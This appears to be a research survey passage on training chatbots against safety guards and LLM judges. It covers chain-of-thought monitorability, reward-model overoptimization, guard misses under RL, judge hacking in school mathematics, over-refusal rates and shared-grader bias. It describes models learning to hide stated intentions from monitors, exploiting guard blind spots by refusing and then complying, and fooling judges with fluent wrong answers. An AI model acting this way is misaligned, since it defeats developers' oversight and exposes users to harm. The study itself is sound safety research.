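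OpenAI, by contrast, recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitors that read the reasoning. The recommendation is one of the early guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, for showing that a training run is safe enough to continue.

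In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI hopes to preserve reasoning that is easy to monitor, such as a model writing that it intends to cheat. A model that leaves this out is harder to monitor. If a grader penalises the written intention, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer intending to cheat or by no longer writing it down. Both earn the same reward, and the second may be easier to learn.

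It isn't clear how much grading it takes to cause this. OpenAI found that it had accidentally shown graders the chain of thought during some of the training for its recent models, and it examined whether this had made the reasoning less useful to monitors. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that monitoring had not become less effective. That is reassuring about accidental grading, but Qwen's reward penalizes the thinking text throughout training, which is a much stronger pressure.

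The Qwen team reported no test of whether the thinking text still revealed unsafe intentions after training. The hybrid model's GPQA score fell from 55.9 to 51.2 with thinking on, but by only 0.9 points with thinking off. Penalising the thinking text might have made the reasoning worse, but the two modes also used different numbers of prompts, and the team didn't train a version in which only the answer was graded.

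AlphaAlign and Self-ReSET both reward only the final answer and the required format. Training still affects the reasoning, because the algorithm makes every part of a high-scoring output more likely. But a model gets no extra reward for making its reasoning look safer than its answer. In Self-ReSET, the streaming guard reads the reasoning and can flag it without lowering the reward.

The two positions partly concern different risks. The Qwen team wanted to keep harmful text away from readers, while OpenAI wants to be able to detect a model that is misbehaving. A company that runs its own chatbot can address both risks by leaving the reasoning ungraded in training and having a guard filter it before users see it. A company that releases an open model can't make anyone use the filter, so it has a stronger incentive to remove harmful reasoning during training.

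## What training does to the harm a guard misses

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. When a guard supplies the reward, the main worry is that the trained model will learn to write harmful responses that the guard labels safe.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to compression. An evaluator reduces everything people care about in a response to one score, so very different responses can score the same, and training then favours whichever the model can produce most easily. The survey also cites a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if training on the measured reward makes true performance worse. By that definition, a model that exploited a guard's misses but became safer overall would not be reward hacking.

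### Rewards that help at first and then do harm

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a model can be trained against an imperfect reward before further training makes it worse. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained chatbots to score highly on them. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose at first and then fell.

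For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the formula

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so a smaller β lets a developer train further before the score turns down. Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α.

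More training data for the reward model also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the real gain over the starting model grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further training brings no more real gain and risks a loss. At that limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the attainable gain by only about a quarter.

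Both experiments used reward models trained on preferences between answers to general requests. A guard is trained on harm labels, so its curve may differ. An average score also can't show whether the harmful responses that remain after training are the ones the guard misses.

### Concentration and escape

Suppose a model gives 100 harmful responses in 1,000 early in training, and the guard passes 15 of them. Later, the model gives 12 harmful responses in 1,000, and the guard passes 5. The missed share, the fraction of harmful responses that the guard passes, has risen from 15% to 42%. But the missed amount, the fraction of all responses that are harmful and passed, has fallen from 1.5% to 0.5%. Lee and colleagues call this combination concentration. If the missed amount rises, they call it escape, because harm has moved to where the guard doesn't detect it. The table adds an invented example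 of escape.

| | Early in training | Later: concentration | Later: escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses in 1,000 | 100 | 12 | 40 |
| Caught by the guard | 85 | 7 | 15 |
| Passed by the guard | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Missed share | 15% | 42% | 63% |
| Missed amount | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Harm can become concentrated in what the guard misses without the model exploiting anything. In the example, training removed 92% of the caught harm and 67% of the missed harm, so the missed share rose even though both kinds fell. A developer who tracked only that share might wrongly think that the model was learning to fool the guard. Tracking only total harm would hide the problem in the last column, where the total fell by 60% but the harm that got past the guard grew by two thirds.

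### Training against Jev

Lee and colleagues looked for both outcomes in 23 training runs. Most runs took their reward from Jev, the commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability. In an earlier test, Jev had passed 11.2% of the harmful responses with high confidence, so the trained models had a known weakness to exploit.

The trained models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run had 300 steps, and at each step the model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts, for 76,800 responses in all. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary instructions. On harmful prompts, the main version of the reward was

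r = 1 − p(harmful)

and on the others it was 1 − p(refusal), which penalised the model for refusing everything.

The other versions each changed one part of this design. A yes-or-no version gave a response to a harmful prompt 1 if p(harmful) was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Two versions used verdicts from GPT-4o mini, one for every response to a harmful prompt and the other only where Jev was uncertain. Another added a helpfulness score on the other prompts, and the last replaced Jev with WildGuard. Each version ran twice with different random seeds, and the yes-or-no and WildGuard versions ran only on Llama.

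Lee and colleagues had two reference judges, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b, label responses without affecting the reward. They counted a response as missed if the judge supplying the reward confidently passed it but a reference judge labelled it harmful. They treated Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label as safe. They compared the first 50 steps of each run with the last 150.

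The table shows six of the Llama runs. The first three columns of figures are percentages of responses to harmful prompts, early and late in training. The last column is the attack success rate on HarmBench after training; before training, the rate was 28.7%.

| Reward and run | All harm, by Qwen3Guard | Missed amount, by Qwen3Guard | Missed amount, by gpt-oss-120b | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
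| Jev's probability, run 1 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 | 4.0% |
| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 | 15.3% |
| Jev, yes or no, run 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 | 16.3% |
| Jev, yes or no, run 2 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 | 16.7% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 1 | 8.8 → 0.4 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 | 4.0% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 2 | 10.1 → 0.6 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 | 6.3% |

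Across both trained models, 11 runs used Jev's probability as the reward. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the missed amount fell in all 11 runs, and seven of the falls were statistically significant. The missed share rose in nine of the 11 by the same labels, so the usual result was concentration. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, the missed amount fell in 10 of the 11.

The extent to which harm became concentrated in what the guard missed varied between runs. In run 1 in the table, the missed amount fell by 64% and the rest of the harm by 72%, so it became only slightly more concentrated. In run 2, the missed amount fell by 25% and the rest by 78%. By the end of that run, Jev was confidently passing nearly a third of the harmful responses, up from an eighth.

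The yes-or-no reward led to escape. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of harm the guard missed rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 points in one and 1.7 in the other. HarmBench attack success still fell by more than 40%, so Lee and colleagues warn that anyone relying on benchmarks alone would have approved this reward. That is true of HarmBench, but total harm on the training prompts hardly fell in run 1, and StrongREJECT scores were slightly worse than before training. Both results would have raised doubts. The yes-or-no reward also seems to have trained the model less effectively in general.

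In a later analysis of the same runs, Lee and colleagues found that the increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where missed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points. Those prompts made up a tenth of the harmful ones and accounted for just over a third of the total increase. The rest came from a rise of about one point on all other subjects, which was too small to be significant. The health finding also depends on Qwen3Guard, since gpt-oss-120b's labels showed no significant change on those prompts.

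When WildGuard was the reward, the two reference judges gave different results. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of missed harm stayed near 0.2%. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, it rose in both runs, significantly so in run 1 (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses Unsafe.

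Run 1 with WildGuard also shows why the strict definition of reward hacking can be too narrow. The published percentages imply that total harm, by gpt-oss-120b's labels, fell from about 10% of responses to 3%, so the model had become safer. But WildGuard passed two thirds of the remaining harm with high confidence. Nobody checked these responses by hand, so gpt-oss-120b may have flagged too many. StrongREJECT scores also got worse after training in both WildGuard runs, which gives gpt-oss-120b's labels some support.

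### Why a yes-or-no reward might let harm through

All these runs used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives each response a weight, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For this reason, the Qwen team dropped prompts whose responses all got the same result from its own training.

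On Llama, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts were uninformative in this way under the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70% to 75% under Jev's probability. On Qwen, the figures were about 85% with GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdicts and 40% with Jev's probability. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such groups by adding a bonus for brevity, so that equally correct answers would earn different rewards.

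Fewer informative groups would explain slow learning, but not why the amount of missed harm rose. A more likely reason for the rise is that a yes-or-no reward is the same for a refusal and a harmful response that the guard confidently misses. Suppose Jev assigns a 1% probability of harm to refusals, 5% to a confident miss and 90% to a harmful response that it catches. The table shows the advantages in two invented groups of eight responses.

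| Group and response | Yes-or-no reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| Seven refusals and one miss: each refusal | 0 | +0.38 |
| Seven refusals and one miss: the miss | 0 | −2.65 |
| Six refusals, one miss, one caught: each refusal | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Six refusals, one miss, one caught: the miss | +0.38 | +0.26 |
| Six refusals, one miss, one caught: the caught response | −2.65 | −2.64 |

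With the yes-or-no reward, the miss gets either no adjustment or the same encouragement as a refusal. With the probability reward, training discourages the miss when the rest of the group are refusals. When the group also contains a caught response, training still encourages the miss, but less than it encourages the refusals. This explanation depends on Jev giving missed harm a slightly higher probability than a refusal, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

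They offer a different explanation, that yes-or-no rewards give a training signal less often, but one that is too large. In groups with any signal, the standard deviation of the rewards was about 0.41 under the yes-or-no reward and 0.06 under the probability reward. But GRPO divides by this standard deviation, and their appendix confirms that the runs normalised rewards, so most of the difference in size disappears. In the table above, a gap of 0.04 between rewards produces the same advantage of −2.65 as a gap of 1.

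Dividing by the group's standard deviation also enlarges the advantages in groups where nearly all responses score alike, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Under a yes-or-no reward, a single caught response in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65, while each of four caught responses gets only −1. With a probability reward, the division can also enlarge meaningless differences, such as a small gap between the probabilities Jev gives two harmless refusals.

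The evidence that the form of the reward matters comes mainly from Llama. When GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdicts replaced some or all of Jev's probabilities, the amount of missed harm rose in all four Llama runs and fell in all four Qwen runs, though none of these changes was significant. Lee and colleagues also didn't test a reward with three or five levels, although three levels would be the natural choice for Qwen3Guard.

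### What people found among the misses

The amounts of missed harm all depend on the reference judges' labels. To check these labels, two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. These runs used Jev's probability with gentler training settings than those in the table of results. The sample included 60 disputed passes, meaning responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labelled Unsafe or Controversial.

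In their final labels, the annotators marked only 8 of the 60 as harmful (13.3%, 95% interval 5% to 23%). Lee and colleagues had used Qwen3Guard's labels to calculate how much harm was missed. Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled Unsafe, the annotators marked only 2 as harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overstate confident misses seven- to ninefold.

The human labels are uncertain too. The two annotators agreed poorly (kappa 0.21), and where they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. Counting a response as harmful if either annotator thought so raises the harmful share from 13.3% to 33.3%. They never both labelled a confident miss harmful. Much of the remaining harm was evidently borderline, and different annotators might well have given a different rate.

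The audit suggests that the guard missed less harm than Qwen3Guard's labels indicate, but it is weaker evidence about how the misses changed during training. By those labels, about 1% of responses to harmful prompts were confident misses at the end of the two audited runs. If one in nine of those was harmful, the true figure was closer to 0.1%. The increase of 1.5 points under the yes-or-no reward might shrink in the same way, but the audit didn't cover those runs, or early responses from any run. If the reference judges were more or less accurate on early responses than on late ones, the measured changes could be too large or too small.

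Qwen3Guard also missed some harm. Jev had confidently passed 10 responses that the final human labels marked as harmful, and 2 of them were among the 98 sampled responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard considered safe. Scaled up, those 2 represent only about 0.1% of the responses that both judges considered safe, but most responses late in training belong to this group. The harm that both judges missed may therefore be about as large as the harm that Qwen3Guard found among Jev's confident passes, though an estimate based on two responses could easily be wrong by a large factor.

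Stronger judges did little better on the 10 responses. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught only the same one. The judges may share Jev's weakness, or they may have disagreed with human labels that another person would also reject. On responses where Jev was uncertain, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge can therefore help, but even a stronger judge that checked every response might miss most of the harmful ones that Jev confidently passes.

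Another possible remedy is to update the judge during training. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the trained model's latest outputs, mixed with 10% older data, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough. This could work for a guard, but only with correct labels for the responses it misses. The audit suggests that neither stronger models nor two annotators would supply those labels reliably.

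### The cost in refusals and helpfulness

Training with Jev's probability made the models safer on HarmBench but worse at ordinary tasks. The table shows both runs with the main settings. The OR-Bench results cover only its hardest prompts, which sound harmful but aren't. The win rate is how often gpt-oss-120b preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 805 ordinary instructions.

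| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench prompts refused | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, with helpfulness score | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, untrained | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen, Jev's probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
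| Qwen, with helpfulness score | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

On harmless prompts, the main reward depended only on whether the model refused, so a short, careless answer could earn the full reward. Llama's average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. Adding a helpfulness score, also from Jev, restored most of the lost quality, and Llama ended up better than the untrained model. No one compared gpt-oss-120b's preferences with people's, but a preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain its verdicts, because the Llama answers it preferred were still shorter than the untrained model's.

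The helpfulness score didn't solve over-refusal. Qwen refused 70.2% of the OR-Bench prompts in one run and 26.6% in the other, although the runs differed only in their random seed. The true rates may be lower, because Qwen3Guard counted the refusals and tends to overcount them, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

Results also depended on when training stopped. In one Llama run that used GPT-4o mini's verdicts, HarmBench attack success was 73.0% at step 100, far worse than before training, then fell to 1.7% at step 200 and ended at 7.7%. With only two runs per setting and such large swings within a run, small HarmBench differences between rewards mean little. The models were also fairly small, and training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Larger models, or models with all their parameters trained, might exploit a judge's misses more or less than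 these did.

### Judge hacking in school mathematics

In mathematics, researchers can measure a judge's misses against known answers instead of another judge's labels. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. An LLM judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's estimate of the probability that the solution was right. The study compared 12 pairings of trained model and judge but did not test any safety guards.

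The models became more convincing to the judges without becoming more accurate. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's answers on new problems to accepting 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A 1-billion-parameter judge from another family accepted every answer by the end, when only 2% were correct. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any pairing. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason it had not improved before. The smaller model made no clear gain even with direct rewards.

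The judges accepted fluent solutions that contained ordinary mistakes. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave their total as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave this answer a score of 0.82 and accepted it.

To measure how deeply a model fooled its judge, Wang used

fooled fraction = (late rate − early rate) / (1 − early rate)

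where both rates are the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start and 47% later, which gives a fooled fraction of 0.37. For the weakest judges it was nearly 1.

Judges that were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones before training had lower fooled fractions (correlation −0.69 across the 12 pairings, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. Size alone was a poor guide across families, because three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Wang's two planned comparisons suggested that a judge doesn't last longer when it is much more capable than the trained model, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of this capability gap from that of the judge's own accuracy.

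These rewards were probabilities, so using a probability as the reward doesn't prevent hacking by itself. Lee and colleagues may have found less hacking because a model can easily earn a high safety reward by refusing, while a model that can't solve a problem has no equally easy way to answer correctly. Jev was probably also harder to fool than most of Wang's judges, several of which accepted around half of all wrong answers before training began.

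The link with accuracy is not enough reason to choose the guard with the best test scores for training, because Wang's judges were general-purpose models with no special training for the task. Wang limits the finding to such judges, citing other work in which more accurate mathematics verifiers were still open to hacking, especially after fine-tuning. Guards are also fine-tuned, so one that does well on a fixed test set may still be easy to exploit in training.

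## Using one guard both to train and to evaluate

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on Qwen3Guard's verdicts and then reports that Qwen3Guard labels 98% of its responses safe. The argument against relying on that figure runs as follows:

1. The guard's errors are systematic, so it tends to miss the same kinds of harmful response every time.
2. Training makes the model write more of whatever the guard scores well, including harmful responses that the guard misses.
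3. When the same guard grades the trained model, it misses those responses again.
4. The guard's safety score can therefore improve without a matching fall in harm.

Guards make systematic errors. Some miss far more harmful responses when the content is told as a story, and different guards often miss the same responses. Random errors would do less damage. If a guard missed a random 12% of harmful responses, no style of harmful response would get a higher average reward than another, and training would still discourage all of them.

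The guard's errors in training also recur in the evaluation. A guard that runs without random sampling gives the same text the same verdict, so a harmful response that it judged safe and rewarded in training will also count as safe in the evaluation. Similar responses will usually get the same verdict too.

The premise about training is the weakest. A model can learn to exploit a guard's misses only if it sometimes writes harmful outputs that the guard fails to flag, and it may have an easier way to score well, such as refusing. Training therefore often reduces real harm. When Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability as the reward, even the outputs that Qwen3Guard labelled harmful but Jev confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs.

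But the reward guard's verdicts may overstate the fall in harm. In the two runs that used WildGuard as the reward, the published rates imply that total harm, as labelled by gpt-oss-120b, fell by 69% and 81%, while the part that WildGuard didn't confidently pass fell by 88% and 91%. If gpt-oss-120b's labels are roughly right, a developer who graded these models with WildGuard would have seen a real improvement but overestimated it. In Wang's mathematics experiments, by contrast, there was no real improvement.

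The argument therefore shows that using one guard for both purposes can overstate safety, not that it will. It applies mainly to good results, because training pushes the reward guard's score up and so makes a high score weak evidence of safety. A falling score is still a useful warning that something has gone wrong.

### Why new test prompts don't solve the problem

Developers usually evaluate a model on prompts kept out of training. This tests whether the model's behaviour generalises beyond the training prompts, but not whether the grader is right.

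If a model has learned to open with a refusal and then comply, as seems to have happened in the WildGuard runs, WildGuard will probably pass such responses to new prompts too. The scores on new and training prompts will then match, and the developer may take this as confirmation. New prompts would reveal the behaviour only if they led the model to write responses that the guard classifies as harmful.

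### Correcting the score for the guard's errors

Rearranging Nguyen and colleagues' formula for a measured rate gives an estimate of the true share of harmful responses:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with both error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample.

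Suppose the guard flags 2% of the trained model's responses. If the guard has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 88%, the true rate of harmful responses is 0.01/0.87, or about 1.1%. But if training has lowered the guard's recall on the new outputs to 30%, the true rate is 0.01/0.29, or about 3.4%. The table shows both cases for 10,000 responses, next to an untrained model that gives harmful responses 10% of the time.

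| | Before training | After, recall still 88% | After, recall down to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1,000 | 115 | 345 |
| Caught | 880 | 101 | 103 |
| Missed | 120 | 14 | 242 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 | 97 |
| Total flagged | 970 | 200 | 200 |

The guard flags 200 responses in both of the later columns, so its score is 98% safe in each. But training has removed nearly nine tenths of the harm in one case and about two thirds in the other, where the number of harmful responses the guard misses has doubled.

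Training can also change the false-alarm rate, because false alarms lower the model's reward and it learns to avoid them. If that rate fell to 0.2% while recall stayed at 88%, the same 2% flag rate would mean a true harm rate of about 2%, nearly twice the first estimate. An outdated false-alarm rate can even produce an impossible estimate. WildGuard flagged none of the responses from the model that the Qwen team trained with the guard-only reward. With a recall of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula would give that model a harm rate of −1.1%.

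*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge separates harmful from harmless responses poorly, because the denominator is then small. If the false-alarm rate in the example could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the estimated harm rate would range from 0.6% to 1.7% with a recall of 88%, but from 1.8% to 5.1% with a recall of 30%.

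The same paper points out that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. That assumption is especially doubtful for a model trained on the judge's own verdicts, so the developer needs human labels on the trained model's outputs. With those labels, there is another method, called PPI++, that doesn't require separate estimates of recall and false alarms:

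estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (guard's rate on the other outputs − guard's rate on the sample)

Suppose people mark 3% of 1,000 sampled responses as harmful, and the guard flags 2.5% of the sample and 2% of the remaining responses. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 3 + 0.5 × (2 − 2.5) = 2.75%. The statistician chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the guard's flags are only weakly related to harm, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the 3% that people marked.

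### Two graders for SafeRL

The Qwen team kept its guard out of the final safety evaluation of Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, citing the risk of "metric hack". It used WildGuard and a large general-purpose Qwen model (Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507) as graders instead. The table restates the results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* as the share of responses that each grader labelled unsafe. The first figure in each cell is for non-thinking mode and the second is for thinking mode.

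| Trained model | Unsafe by the Qwen judge | Unsafe by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5% / 56.2% | 35.3% / 41.0% |
| Guard-only reward | 0.3% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Hybrid reward | 13.5% / 16.6% | 1.9% / 2.6% |

In non-thinking mode, the Qwen judge classified 86.5% of the hybrid model's responses as safe, while WildGuard classified 98.1% as safe. The Qwen judge therefore flagged about seven times as many responses as unsafe. If the team graded one response to each of its 2,210 test prompts, the two graders must have disagreed on at least 250 of them. In its written findings, the team gives only WildGuard's more favorable figures for the hybrid model's safety.

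At least one grader's error rates must have differed between the models, so a constant difference in strictness can't explain these results. If each grader's recall and false-alarm rate had stayed the same for all three models, both measured unsafe rates would rise linearly with the true rate, and therefore in a fixed ratio to each other. But WildGuard's rate rises by 0.14 points for every point on the Qwen judge's from the guard-only model to the hybrid model, and by 0.86 from the hybrid model to the untrained one. The pattern is almost the same in thinking mode.

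The figures don't show which grader that was. The hybrid model answers most harmful requests in some form, and the Qwen judge may have flagged careful answers on dangerous subjects. The guard-only model gives few such answers because it usually refuses. WildGuard may also have missed a kind of harmful answer that became common in training. Having people label about a hundred of the disputed responses would probably have settled the question. Both graders rated the hybrid model much safer than the untrained one, but its remaining rate of harmful responses could be from about 2% to 14%, or outside that range if both graders are wrong.

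The Qwen team still used the reward guard for part of its evaluation. It measured safety and refusals over the course of training with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the reward. The team takes the resulting curves as confirmation that the hybrid reward makes the model steadily safer. The curves do show that the model learned to score well on the guard, but the argument above applies to them in full.

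### How independent the substitutes are

The large Qwen judge was the stricter of the two graders, although it isn't very independent of Qwen3Guard. Another version of the same model helped label the guard's training data, so the judge would be expected to share some of the guard's misses and therefore to be lenient with the trained model. Any harm that both Qwen models miss would still be absent from the judge's figure.

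Zhang and colleagues separated the two roles more cleanly in their Self-ReSET experiments. Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards, and two models from other developers did the grading, with Llama Guard 3 judging safety and GPT-4o identifying refusals. But an outside grader must also detect harm well. On responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 45.2 in the Qwen team's comparison, against 69.8 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode. If Llama Guard 3 misses more harm in general, it may also miss much of what Qwen3Guard missed in training. Zhang and colleagues reported no second safety grader. They too used Qwen3Guard for some training curves, and they based their claim that Self-ReSET learns faster than ordinary training partly on those curves.

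Using separate guards for training and evaluation is particularly important when one family of models supplies most of the reward. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), Qwen3Guard scores both safety and compliance, and Qwen3-32B penalises answers that falsely state that a rule was looked up, so another Qwen model would be a poor choice of outside grader.

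There is some direct evidence that judges favour models from their own company, though it comes from LLM judges rather than guards. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, found that a Gemini judge gave Gemini's replies an average score of 4.14, while judges from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same replies 3.16. Part of this gap arises because the Gemini judge was lenient in general. It flagged 9.7% of replies in crisis conversations as failures, while the Claude judge flagged 30.8%.

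*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tried to separate each judge's bias towards its own company's model from its general leniency by subtracting its leniency towards other companies' models. After this adjustment, GPT-5.5 was still about 11 percentage points more favourable to its own company's model, although a related estimate for GPT-5.5 alone was compatible with no effect. Pooling all four judges gave clearer evidence of a modest bias.

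*AURA-Eval* (2026) found almost no bias from judges that came from the same company as the model being tested. It grades the safety of AI agents with a panel of three judges, and four of the tested models shared a company with one judge. Replacing that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed the share of safe verdicts by at most 2.0 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. However, the other two judges stayed on the panel, which would have reduced the effect of any bias. These results suggest that a grader from the same company as the tested model can still be used, with caution.

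A more basic form of separation is to keep the evaluator's scores out of training. *PsyEvo* (2026), which presents a counselling agent that learns from its own sessions, checked that the external judge's scores never entered the prompts, stored values or losses used in learning. That rules out direct leakage, but it doesn't make the training reward independent of the judge's scores. The two had a correlation of 0.56, and the paper notes that a positive correlation doesn't establish independence. It could reflect real quality, shared bias or both.

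### What several outside graders can add

*ShallowDefend* (2026), which presents a method for defending chatbots against jailbreaks spread over several messages, includes one of the fuller tests. The researchers trained models with two kinds of reward, one from an external source and one they call self-verified. They then regraded the results on five benchmarks with five judges that were not used in training: gpt-oss-20b, StrongREJECT, the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard.

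The self-verified reward came first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and benchmark. The external reward came third or fourth in nine of them, including all five that used one set of human-written jailbreaks. If the researchers had used a single judge, they might not have noticed that only the self-verified reward's result held up across judges and benchmarks. They sensibly limited their claim to that reward.

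They go a little too far in concluding that the agreement indicates "genuinely safer behavior". The agreement is good evidence that the method didn't exploit the quirks of one judge, but five judges can share a weakness. The rankings of two rival methods give some reason to suspect this. One method led under gpt-oss-20b, StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier, while the other led under both guards. If the researchers had used only the two guards, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, they wouldn't have seen that the order depended on the type of judge.

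### Choosing checkpoints or data by guard score

A guard can influence a model without supplying its reward. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may release the one that a guard flags least often. Suppose 4% of one checkpoint's responses are harmful and the guard catches 85% of them, while 5% of another's are harmful and the guard catches only half. If the guard also wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it flags 4.4% of all responses from the first checkpoint and 3.5% from the second. The developer would release the second, although it produces more harmful responses and about four times as many of them get past the guard.

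This effect is usually weaker than that of a reward, because choosing among ten checkpoints can't create a new way of getting past the guard. But checkpoints can differ a lot. In the first WildGuard run, HarmBench attack success rose from 28.7% before training to 38.3% after 100 steps, then was 4.0% after 300. Qwen3Guard had labelled at least 95.5% of responses to harmful training prompts Safe or Controversial in every 25-step window after the first. The two measurements used different prompts, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer who stopped at step 100 because of the guard's score would have released a model that did worse on HarmBench than the original.

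An outside grader can gradually lose its independence in the same way. If a team tries 20 versions of a reward and keeps the one that produces the model with the best WildGuard score, that score has been used to select the model and is no longer a fully independent check on it. The team would need a grader that wasn't used in the selection, or people, for the final evaluation.

Guards also help choose training data. *GR-SAP* (2026) has a model generate its own safety examples, which developers can mix into later fine-tuning so that the model keeps its earlier safety training. It uses WildGuard both to prepare the data and to score harm, and justifies this partly by comparing WildGuard with Llama Guard 3 on four models that WildGuard had no part in shaping. On WildGuard's own prompts, the two guards ranked the models in the same order, with Mistral's model the most harmful at 19.7% by WildGuard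 and 16.1% by Llama Guard 3. This supports using WildGuard to grade such models, but it doesn't show that the two guards would still agree after WildGuard had helped select the training data.

Chang and colleagues had a similar overlap and tested whether it mattered. Their small models learned to refuse partly from WildGuard's training data, and WildGuard then judged their refusals. Their main finding was that two models break on more of the same jailbreaks if they share a pretraining run. In one comparison, sharing a run raised the correlation between the models by 0.175. When the researchers replaced the safety examples used in fine-tuning with other public data, the increase was 0.178, so the overlap evidently didn't cause the result. On a smaller sample, the increase was 0.203 with WildGuard's labels and 0.156 with the researchers' own. The effect therefore doesn't depend on using WildGuard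 as the judge, though WildGuard's labels may have inflated it.

### What each remedy can detect

| Check | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reward guard on new prompts | Safe behaviour that doesn't generalise | The guard's own misses |
| A different guard | Misses specific to the reward guard | Misses that the two guards share |
| Two reference judges | Results that depend on the choice of judge | Which judge is right, or what both miss |
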